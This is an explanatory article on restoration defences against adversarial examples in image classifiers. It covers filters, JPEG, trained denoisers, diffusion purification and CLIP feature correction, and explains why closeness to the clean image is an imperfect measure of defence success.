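# Restoration defences against adversarial examples: measuring how close restored images come to the clean originals

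## Adversarial examples and the idea of restoring the input

A restoration defence rebuilds an image before a neural network classifies it. It is meant to counter attackers, who can make small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that cause the network to mislabel it. Researchers often judge such a defence by how close the rebuilt image comes to the original. This closeness is a proxy for what the classifier's owner wants, which is correct labels under attack, and an image close to the original can still be misclassified.

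### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. We write this list as x, with every entry between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). An image classifier f takes x and returns a label f(x), which is correct if it equals the true label y. The classifier is a neural network that computes in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list, and the list at layer l is the feature vector f_l(x). The last list holds one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

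The weakness of these networks became widely known through *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they chose. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that did this and was very close to the original. In one set of photographs, every altered version was classified as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Here x is the clean original, x* is an adversarial example made from it, and the difference δ = x* − x is the perturbation.

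Much larger random changes do less harm than adversarial ones, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none of the adversarial versions correctly, although those looked almost identical to the originals.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves each of n pixel values by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large in an image with many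 pixels even though each value changes very little. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and a one-step attack based on that assumption fooled a wide variety of models.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker with complete freedom could paint over the picture and change what it shows. Researchers therefore cap the size of the perturbation, and the cap, ε, is the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring size dominate the work on images:

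‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i| (the ℓ∞ norm)

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) (the ℓ2 norm)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, to which every changed value contributes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a common digital image, or about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

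Real attackers need not respect such a budget. *NAPPure* (2025), for example, studies attacks that do more than add small amounts to pixel values, and finds that restorers designed for added perturbations can do harm when used against these attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets describe real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

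### Undoing the tampering

The classifier labels x correctly and x* wrongly, and the perturbation is the only difference between them, so removing it should remove the error. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call it "a natural idea" to denoise the image before classifying it. A restorer R produces the restored image x̂ = R(x*), which the classifier labels f(x̂). Restorers range from ordinary JPEG compression to networks that generate images. The residual perturbation, x̂ − x, is any tampering or damage that remains, and a perfect restorer would leave none.

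Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, put the intuition as an inequality:

‖R(x*) − x‖ ≤ ‖x* − x‖

On this view, the restored image is at least as close to the clean original as the tampered image was. Their own measurements on one popular family of restorers contradict this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the word "restore". Its maps of how restorers respond to small perturbations show few regions where the original response returns, and many where the restorer only smooths the perturbation or changes its direction.

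R is separate from the classifier, so the owner can add it without retraining anything. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, describe the approach as "plug-and-play". One restorer can also serve several classifiers. Liao and colleagues trained a restorer using Inception v3 and then put it in front of a ResNet. On images attacked with a budget of 16/255, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a restorer made for the ResNet itself. This was a mild test, because the attacks targeted Inception v3 and took no account of the restorer. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also reports reusing its restorers with two classifiers. Not every method leaves the classifier unchanged, however, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) also trains it on restored images.

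The main alternative to restoration is adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on adversarial examples. This takes a lot of computation and often protects poorly against kinds of attack that were missing from the training. Restoration avoids that retraining, but it can be slow to run. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier restorer that needs about 47 seconds for a single image on a high-end graphics processor, and *NADD* was partly an effort to reduce that to one second.

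### Near, correct, and correct under attack

Someone who says that a restorer works may mean that x̂ is near x, that the classifier labels x̂ correctly, or that the label stays correct even when the attacker knows about the restorer. An invented four-pixel image is enough to show how these claims differ.

Let the clean original be x = (0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50). The classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃ + x₄ and returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The score for x is 0.10, so the classifier correctly returns "cat". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The result, x* = (0.52, 0.58, 0.53, 0.47), scores −0.14, so the classifier returns "dog".

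The first restorer, averaging, pairs the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth, then replaces each pixel with the mean of its pair. The second, half-averaging, moves each pixel halfway to that mean. The third averages and then brightens the whole picture by 0.10.

| What the classifier receives | Pixel values | ℓ2 distance from x | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | cat |
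| x*, no restorer | 0.52, 0.58, 0.53, 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.14 | dog |
| x* after half-averaging | 0.535, 0.565, 0.515, 0.485 | 0.03 | −0.02 | dog |
| x* after averaging and brightening | 0.65, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat |
| x* after averaging | 0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | cat |
| A new attack, after averaging | 0.52, 0.52, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.02 | dog |

Half-averaging halves the attacked image's distance from the original, but the label is still wrong. Brightening leaves the image more than three times as far from the original as the attack did, yet the label is right because the weights add up to zero, so overall brightness has no effect on the score. Plain averaging recovers x exactly from the old attack, but this zero distance does not show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about the averaging. Such an attacker will avoid changes that cancel within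 a pair. For example, the attacker can lower both pixels of the left pair by 0.03 and raise both pixels of the right pair by the same amount. This change is the same size as the old attack, but averaging leaves it intact, and the label changes from cat back to dog.

Researchers can measure the distance between a restored image and its clean original only in experiments, where they make the adversarial image x* from the clean image x and have both. In ordinary use, a defender receives a single image with no indication of whether somebody has altered it, and a defender who had the clean original would simply classify that instead. It is easier to check the label in ordinary use, because a person can look at the image and say what it shows.

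A restorer in service can measure how far its output lies from the incoming image. Nguyen and colleagues relate this distance to labels through two conditions: a "class condition", that the restored image should receive the same label as the original, and a "proximity condition", that it should lie within some distance κ of the input. Since the true class is unknown when the defence runs, proximity is an indirect route to the right label, and it works only if the classifier changes little within small regions. Adversarial examples exist because classifiers sometimes change a great deal within small regions, so this assumption is weakest where the defence most depends on it. If the incoming image is already adversarial, pulling the output towards it can also rebuild the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues blame this for the poor results of an earlier restorer, and their own method requires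 a minimum distance from the input as well as a maximum.

Nearness to x is thus a convenient proxy for the two things a defender wants. It requires no true labels, and it gives a graded score that a developer can use to train a restorer, whereas a label is only right or wrong.

### Attackers who know about the restorer

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sorted attackers by what they know when they examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Their "zero-knowledge" attacker works on the bare classifier, unaware of any defence. Their "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the defence and all its parameters. (They also considered an attacker who knows the type of defence but lacks the trained copy.) The same division carries over to restorers. An oblivious attack ignores the restorer, while an adaptive attack targets the restorer and the classifier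 together:

Oblivious: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adaptive: choose δ to maximise L(f(R(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the true label. Adding R inside the formula is a seemingly small change that can have a drastic effect. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on handwritten digits caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks. Adaptive attacks on the same detector succeeded every time, with about 10% more distortion.

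Carlini and colleagues treat resistance to an oblivious attacker as an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not suggest a defence will withstand stronger attacks. Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle requires a system to remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, but cannot reasonably count on hiding the method.

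Researchers score such tests with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test images that receive the correct label with the restorer in place, f(R(x)) = y. It matters because the restorer processes every image, attacked or not, and may damage clean ones. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that receive the correct label, f(R(x*)) = y. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 96.36% and a robust accuracy of zero. With DiffPure, a well-known restorer, in front of such a network, clean accuracy was 92.50% and robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 42.20%.

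Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, and the literature uses terms loosely. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy on ready-made adversarial images that are then passed through the restorer, which is an oblivious test. Liao and colleagues call some of their attacks "white-box", a term that normally implies full knowledge of the system, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be correct. The type of attack can change the result substantially. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a restorer for an AI agent working on web-shop pages, and accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% to 8.3% once the attack took the compression into account. The test used only 60 pages, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

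Even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Testers usually cannot compute the worst perturbation within the budget exactly, so they measure accuracy against the best attack they can find, and a better attack can only lower the figure. DiffPure's developers first reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei recount that a later evaluation of the same defence, with a more accurate attack, measured 46.84%.

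## How restoration defences rebuild an image

A restored image can differ from the clean original because part of the attack remains, or because the restorer has damaged the picture. The residual perturbation splits exactly into these two parts:

R(x*) − x = [R(x) − x] + [R(x*) − R(x)]

The damage, R(x) − x, is the change the restorer makes to a clean image. The surviving attack, R(x*) − R(x), is the difference the perturbation still makes after restoration. (If the restorer uses random numbers, this split holds when it uses the same ones for both images.) A restorer that did nothing would cause no damage but leave the whole perturbation in place, while one that returned the same grey square for every input would remove every attack along with the image content. Practical restorers lie between these extremes, and their design largely determines whether the damage or the surviving attack is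 larger.

### Filters and JPEG compression

The simplest restorers apply a fixed rule and need no training. An averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of a small block around it. A Gaussian filter does the same but gives nearer pixels more weight, and a median filter takes the middle value of the block. Liao and colleagues mention all three among the early defences. These filters suit perturbations that vary sharply from one pixel to the next, in images where neighbouring pixels are mostly similar.

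Averaging and Gaussian filters are linear, so R(x + δ) = R(x) + R(δ). The filter therefore leaves a blurred copy of the perturbation, whatever the picture shows. Averaging nine independent random errors shrinks their typical size to a third, but a shift shared by all nine pixels passes through unchanged, as in the four-pixel example. The filter also softens the picture's edges and removes fine texture. A wider filter weakens more perturbations but blurs the picture more.

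JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine ripples. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size, with larger steps for the fine ripples that people hardly notice. Suppose the step for one pattern is 10. Strengths of 12 and 14 both round to 10, so a perturbation that raises the strength from 12 to 14 vanishes. But if the same perturbation raises the strength from 14 to 16, the rounded value jumps from 10 to 20, and the restored images differ five times as much as the inputs did. JPEG thus removes some perturbations and enlarges others, and its rounding adds some error to every image, attacked or not.

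Some rules suit only one kind of picture. Liao and colleagues cite a study of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, that included turning every pixel black or white. This would remove most of a photograph's content, but it changes a digit little because the digit is nearly black and white already. A faint perturbation then changes the result only where a pixel is close to the threshold.

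*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier defence that tries to repair images after an attack by combining wavelet denoising with super-resolution. The denoising suppresses weak fine-scale variation, and the super-resolution network adds plausible detail as it enlarges the image. The added detail makes the image sharper, but it comes from the network's training and may not match the detail that the denoising removed.

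### Trained denoisers

A trained denoiser learns from examples how to undo an attack. Liao and colleagues took 30,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection with 1,000 categories, and attacked each in seven ways, with budgets drawn at random between 1 and 16 brightness steps. This gave them 210,000 attacked images, each with a known original. They then adjusted the denoiser's parameters to reduce the pixel loss

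L = ‖x − R(x*)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the original and the restored image.

Their first denoiser was an autoencoder, a design that other researchers had already tried as a defence on handwritten digits. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers called the bottleneck, and a decoder, which rebuilds a full-sized image from them. The bottleneck can't hold every detail, so training favours patterns that many pictures share. This tends to remove erratic perturbations, but it also removes fine detail from the picture itself.

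Liao and colleagues' measurements suggest that nearly all of the autoencoder's error comes from damage it does to the image itself. Its pixel loss was 0.036 on untouched photographs and stayed between 0.036 and 0.037 on attacked ones as the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The weaker attacks changed the images by only 0.018 on the same scale, so the restored images were about twice as far from the originals as the attacked ones were.

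Their second denoiser, a U-Net, makes two changes to this design. It adds side connections that carry detail from each level of the encoder directly to the decoder level of the same resolution, so the detail need not pass through the bottleneck. It also outputs an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂, in place of a whole picture, and subtracts it from the input:

x̂ = x* − δ̂

Since x* = x + δ, the residual perturbation is δ − δ̂, which is the error in the estimate. If the U-Net outputs zeros, the image passes through unchanged, so the U-Net does not have to reconstruct the image to preserve it. On clean photographs, its pixel loss was 0.015, less than half the autoencoder's. The classifier labelled 76.7% of these photographs correctly without a restorer, 75.3% after the U-Net and 58.3% after the autoencoder.

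The U-Net has a similar weakness, because the side connections that preserve fine detail can also preserve a fine perturbation. The estimate δ̂ also depends on the attacks in the training set. If an unfamiliar attack produces a poor estimate, subtracting that estimate may remove little of the perturbation or even add a new error. Liao and colleagues' best-known restorer has the same U-Net structure, but they trained it to match a classifier's features instead of pixels.

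### Projection onto realistic images

A denoiser trained on pairs needs examples of attacks, which a defender cannot collect for attacks that do not exist yet. Several defences from 2017 and 2018 avoided this problem by learning only what normal images look like. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and recognisable pictures fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Researchers often call this part the manifold of normal images. If an attack pushes a picture slightly off the manifold, a restorer might undo the attack by moving the picture to a nearby point on it.

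*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) approximates the manifold with autoencoders trained only on clean images, to minimise the mean squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. A detector measures how much an autoencoder changes an incoming image and rejects the image if the change exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold using normal images, so that the detector would rarely reject them. Another detector compares the classifier's scores before and after reconstruction. Images that pass the detectors go through a "reformer", another autoencoder, and the classifier labels its output.

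The reformer is trained without attacked images, so it isn't taught what output an attacked image should produce. Meng and Chen expected its output to stay close to the input while moving towards the manifold. In their illustration with handwritten digits, the perturbations looked patternless before restoration, but the differences between the restored images and their originals were shaped like the digits. This is consistent with an error that comes mostly from redrawing the digit, with little visible trace of the attack.

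Autoencoders also vary in how strictly they compress the image. Meng and Chen's digit autoencoder halves the image's height and width in its middle layers. Their CIFAR-10 version has three small layers and no such reduction, so it is closer to a learned filter than to a summary of the picture. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, objects that an image an autoencoder reconstructs well need not lie close to the manifold of normal images. An autoencoder may copy some unnatural inputs faithfully, including their perturbations.

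Meng and Chen also made the choice of restorer unpredictable. They trained a group of autoencoders A₁ to Aₙ together, rewarding each for accurate reconstruction and the group for disagreement:

L(x) = Σ MSE(x, A_i(x)) − α Σ MSE(A_i(x), Ā(x))

MSE is the mean squared pixel difference, Ā(x) is the average output of the autoencoders, and α sets the weight on disagreement. At run time the system picks one autoencoder at random, so an attacker must find a perturbation that defeats many of them. Raising α adds to this protection by making the autoencoders more varied, but it also makes them less accurate, so their outputs are less close to x.

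*Defense-GAN* (2018) replaces the single pass through an autoencoder with a search. It uses the generator G from a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to turn short lists of random numbers into realistic images. Given an attacked image, the method looks for the list z whose generated image lies nearest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x*‖₂², and x̂ = G(z*)

The search starts from R random lists and improves each with L steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes z in the direction that reduces the distance. The best result becomes the restored image. *Defense-GAN* varied L and R in its experiments because a short search may stop far from the best match.

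Every pixel of the output comes from the generator, so an attack can affect the output only by changing which z the search finds. The restored image can still differ greatly from the original, because the generator may be unable to produce the original. If the image shows an unusual face or an object in a rare position, the generator may have no exact match, and even a perfect search will return a different image. The search also minimises the distance to the attacked image x*, because the clean original x is unknown, and the generated image nearest to x* may not be the nearest to x. Some later versions shorten the search by training an encoder to predict z directly from the image.

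PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model, which assigns a probability to each pixel given the pixels before it, and changes the image to make it more probable under that model. This makes the image more typical of the training set, but the clean original may have been unusual, so the change can also erase real detail. Energy-based restorers also move the image towards higher probability, using repeated small, partly random steps.

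### Diffusion restoration

A diffusion model generates images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. In training, it receives clean images with known amounts of random noise and learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a restorer by starting from a partly noised copy of the attacked image. Their method, DiffPure, needs no attacked images for training. It works as follows:

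1. Choose a stopping time t* between 0, where the image has no added noise, and 1, where almost nothing but noise remains.
2. Mix the attacked image with random noise n, drawn separately for every pixel value from a normal distribution: x(t*) = √ᾱ · x* + √(1 − ᾱ) · n. The number ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the stopping time increases.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing noise in small steps.
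4. Pass the result, x̂, to the classifier.

If ᾱ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a common scale for these models, the mixing keeps √0.9, or about 95%, of the picture's strength and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.063 on this scale, so the noise is typically about five times as large. The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but broad shapes spanning many pixels remain recoverable.

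Liu and Wei write the reverse process as a series of separate steps, each of which computes a slightly cleaner image from the current one:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · n̂(x_t, t)] + σ_t · n′

Here n̂(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t. The step subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise and divides by √α_t to undo the shrinking that one step of noising caused. It then adds a small amount of fresh noise, n′, scaled by σ_t. By the last step, the model has replaced the texture that the noise destroyed with texture typical of its training images.

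The output is random because the method draws random numbers both when it adds noise to the image and at each reverse step. Liu and Wei restored the same image repeatedly with different random numbers and found that the directions in which the restorer moved it had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the random numbers and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the internal randomness accounts for roughly 170 times as much variation in the output as input changes of the size an attacker might make. A single restored image is therefore a poor guide to how far the next one will lie from the original at any particular pixel.

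A deterministic reverse process uses the estimated noise to predict the finished image, then mixes that prediction with the same estimated noise at a slightly lower level, so it needs no fresh random numbers. Nie and colleagues found that a deterministic version had slightly higher clean accuracy (90.79% compared with 89.02%) but much lower accuracy under attack, which they attribute to the lack of randomness. Researchers still dispute how much of the benefit of randomness is real protection and how much comes from making the defence harder to test.

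#### Choosing the stopping time

Nie and colleagues support the noising step by proving that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean images steadily decreases as noise is added. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Enough noise would make the two distributions almost indistinguishable, but it would also erase what the pictures show. The theorem applies to populations of images and does not establish that any individual image returns to its original.

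Their second theorem does concern individual images. It limits the distance between the restored image and the clean original, with high probability and provided that the network's corrections stay below a certain size. In the notation used here, the limit is

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(1/ᾱ − 1) · C + γ · C_s

C is slightly larger than √(2d) for an image with d pixel values, C_s reflects the maximum size of the network's corrections, and γ grows with the stopping time. At t* = 0 the restorer does nothing, and the distance equals the size of the perturbation. For any later stopping time, the upper limit on the distance exceeds the size of the perturbation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that restoration brings an image closer to x.

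The limit is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with ᾱ = 0.9, the middle term alone exceeds 26, whereas an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves the image by at most about 3.5 on the same scale. Nie and colleagues use the formula to argue for short stopping times. It shows why more noise permits more damage, but it is of little use for predicting the actual distance.

They chose the stopping time, t*, by experiment. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. They used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks and 0.15 for ImageNet. They used 0.4 and 0.5 for classifying whether people in face photographs wore eyeglasses. A broad attribute like eyeglasses may survive more noise than the details that separate similar categories, although the attack budget was also larger in the face experiments.

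Later researchers tried to avoid the trade-off by guiding the reverse steps towards the attacked image. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two such methods. Guidance lets the defence add noise for longer without losing the picture's content, but the attacked image used as the guide still contains the perturbation.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge two limits of DiffPure. Its running time grows in proportion to t*, which rules out real-time use, and it cannot defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

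### Masking and rebuilding patches

DiffPure adds noise to the whole image, while Liu, Lian and colleagues delete parts of the image and rebuild them from the rest. They reason from a linear classifier, where halving a perturbation everywhere reduces its expected effect as much as removing it from half of the pixels. Since a perturbation that is only shrunk keeps a proportional part of its effect, they aim to block it from each patch completely.

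The restorer IMPure divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and sorts them at random into groups of equal size. An encoder processes each group separately, so a group's encoded features contain no information from the other groups. To rebuild a group, IMPure replaces its features with a blank placeholder, and a decoder fills in the missing patches from the other groups' features. It repeats this for every group and assembles the rebuilt patches into a complete image. As a result, no rebuilt patch depends on the perturbed pixels in its own position.

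Liu and colleagues observe that attacks often perturb similar areas, such as two patches of sky or grass, in similar ways, so the decoder can still copy part of a perturbation from one area to another. To guard against this, the researchers mix random portions of the attacked image back into the restored one during training, then penalise differences between the features of the mixture and those of the clean original. They also apply a pixel loss, so IMPure, like Liao and colleagues' denoisers, learns from pairs of clean and attacked images.

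The damage depends on how well a patch can be predicted from its surroundings. The method can continue a brick wall convincingly, but it has little basis for recovering a small object that fits entirely inside one patch. Liu and colleagues tested IMPure on photographs that their classifiers had all labelled correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100%. Restoring these photographs without any attack applied lowered accuracy to between 85.86% and 87.54% across the three classifiers, so rebuilding alone changed the label of about one image in seven or eight.

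*AMRM-Pure* also uses a model that fills in missing patches, but the rebuilt patches never appear in the output. The method uses the model's reconstruction error as a measure of how disturbed the image is. It hides some patches of the attacked image, has the model predict them from the visible ones, and computes the squared difference between the predictions and the hidden patches. It then changes the pixels of the input in the direction that reduces this error:

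x^s = Clip(x^{s−1} − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x^{s−1})), η)

L_rec is the reconstruction error, and its gradient ∇L_rec measures how the error changes with each pixel. λ is the step size, and clipping keeps the total change to any pixel within η. The procedure closely resembles a common attack, but it changes pixels to reduce the reconstruction error rather than to increase a classifier's loss.

Attention weights determine how much each visible patch contributes to rebuilding a missing one. In one example from *AMRM-Pure*, the model rebuilt a hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and nearby patches. After an almost invisible attack, it gave high weight to distant patches with different colours and shapes. Ideally, the restorer would return the attention weights to those of the clean original, but a defender does not have the original, so *AMRM-Pure* reduces the reconstruction error instead.

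The paper treats reducing the error on attacked images and reducing the change in attention as equivalent aims, but its theorem supports only a weaker claim. The theorem is an inequality relating the two quantities, and its constants could make the relation loose. Experiments on 100 to 150 images per data set better support substituting one aim for the other, since the error and the change in attention rose together under attack and fell together during restoration.

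Unlike IMPure, this method limits how much it can change the image. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε and the restorer may change each value by at most η, no value in the restored image can differ from the clean original by more than ε + η. Fine detail mostly survives because the method adjusts existing pixels instead of generating new ones. The perturbation may also survive where it has little effect on the reconstruction error or where removing it would require a correction larger than η.

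### Restoring features without rebuilding an image

A defence can also correct the features that a network computes from an image, leaving the pixels unchanged. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and captions similar feature vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". It chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

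CLIPure begins with the feature vector v of the incoming image and moves it towards vectors that are more typical of real photographs. The simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, compares v with the vector b for the incomplete phrase "a photo of a", which names no category. It treats a higher cosine similarity to b as a sign of a more normal image and repeats three operations:

1. Separate v into its length r and its direction u.
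2. Calculate how a small change in u would alter cos(v, b), and move u in the direction that increases it.
3. Combine the new direction with the old length r to get the updated v.

The label then comes from the usual comparison with category phrases. Separating the vector's length from its direction was essential. When Zhang and colleagues updated the vector without separating the two, they struggled to get above 10% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, despite extensive tuning.

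CLIPure-Cos has to stop early. Cosine similarity to b is highest when v points in exactly the same direction as b, but an image moved that far would lose every trace of its category, so all images would receive the same label. CLIPure-Cos therefore moves v only a limited distance, to correct the attack before erasing the content, much as DiffPure relies on a short stopping time.

The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL·E 2 to estimate how normal a vector is. The diffusion model works on CLIP's feature vectors instead of pixels. CLIPure-Diff adds random noise to v, measures how accurately the model estimates that noise, and moves v in the direction that would improve the estimate. Because the noise is random, the output varies between runs, whereas CLIPure-Cos gives the same result every time.

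Zhang and colleagues worked with features because clean and attacked images are easier to tell apart there. In a test with 512 ImageNet photographs, a strong diffusion model working on pixels assigned similar likelihoods to clean and attacked images, while both CLIP-based measures separated them far more clearly. The approach is also fast because neither version of the defence generates an image. CLIPure-Cos took 0.00041 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.00036 for CLIP alone and 2.22 for DiffPure. The approach needs no training beyond CLIP's own, but unlike a pixel restorer, it cannot be placed in front of an arbitrary classifier.

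CLIPure produces no restored image x̂, so the pixel error ‖x̂ − x‖ is undefined and comparisons of restorers by pixel error have to leave CLIPure out. Its remaining error is the difference between the corrected feature vector and the vector CLIP would give the clean original, which researchers can measure as the angle between the two vectors.

The training targets in the table below explain much of the error that each restorer leaves in an image. Only two of the families were trained directly, on pairs of clean and attacked images, to return an attacked image to its own original.

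| Family and example | Training target | Trained on clean and attacked pairs? | Random output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and JPEG | None; a fixed rule | No | No |
| Denoisers of Liao and colleagues | Recover the original's pixels from the attacked image | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder projection: MagNet | Reproduce clean images | No | Yes, if it picks among several autoencoders |
| Generator search: *Defense-GAN* | Generate realistic images | No | Yes, from random starting points |
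| Diffusion: DiffPure | Estimate noise added to clean images | No | Yes |
| Patch rebuilding: IMPure | Match the original's pixels and features | Yes | Yes, from the random grouping of patches |
| Patch-guided correction: *AMRM-Pure*, basic version | Predict hidden patches | No | Yes, from the random choice of hidden patches |
| Feature correction: CLIPure-Cos | Match images with captions | No | No |
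| Feature correction: CLIPure-Diff | Estimate noise added to image features | No | Yes |

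## Pixel-level error as a measure of restoration

The simplest way to summarise the residual perturbation, x̂ − x, is to square the error at every pixel value and take the average. The result is the mean squared error, or MSE:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x̂_i − x_i)²

Here n is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Two other common figures express the same quantity in different units:

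‖x̂ − x‖₂ = √(n · MSE)

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB) and is higher for closer images. It depends on the mean squared error (MSE) and on L, the width of the brightness range, which is 1 for values between 0 and 1 and 255 for whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, note that PSNR helps in comparing images with different brightness ranges but otherwise tells us nothing more than MSE. Cutting the MSE to a tenth raises PSNR by 10 dB. Halving the ℓ2 distance cuts the MSE to a quarter and raises PSNR by about 6 dB.

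The table converts between the three figures for a 32 by 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | MSE | PSNR | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 at every value | 0.000015 | 48.1 dB | 0.22 |
| Random noise, uniform between −8/255 and 8/255 | 0.00033 | 34.8 dB | 1.00 |
| 8/255 at every value, up or down | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB | 1.74 |
| Whole image brighter by 0.10 | 0.010 | 20.0 dB | 5.54 |

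The noise row uses ε²/3, the average square of a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. MSE is an average and PSNR is computed from it, so neither depends on image size, whereas the ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of n. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a change of 8/255 at every value still gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, but the ℓ2 distance is 12.2.

### The score for doing nothing

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacked image has an MSE of at most ε² and a PSNR of at least −20 · log₁₀ ε. This minimum PSNR is 36.1 dB for a budget of 4/255, 30.1 dB for 8/255 and 24.0 dB for 16/255.

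A restorer that returns its input unchanged gives no protection, yet its PSNR is at least 30.1 dB against every attack within the 8/255 budget. That is a respectable score by the standards of image compression. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) reports 22.0 dB for a photograph of buildings compressed until the tiles lost their detail.

Many attacks stay well above the limit because they don't use the full budget at every pixel. Liu and Wei measured an average ℓ2 distance of 1.077 between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their originals, before any restoration. That corresponds to about 34.2 dB. Suppose a restorer then scores 32 dB. Against an attack that uses the whole budget everywhere, it has brought the image about 2 dB closer to the original. Against the attack that Liu and Wei used, it has moved the image further away by about the same amount. The score of 32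 dB can't distinguish these cases, so a pixel score for a restored image needs the score of the unrestored image beside it. The difference between them is the gain:

gain = PSNR(x̂, x) − PSNR(x*, x) = 20 · log₁₀(‖x* − x‖₂ / ‖x̂ − x‖₂)

A restored image can have a positive gain and still get the wrong label. In the earlier four-pixel example, half-averaging gains 6 dB, but the label is still wrong.

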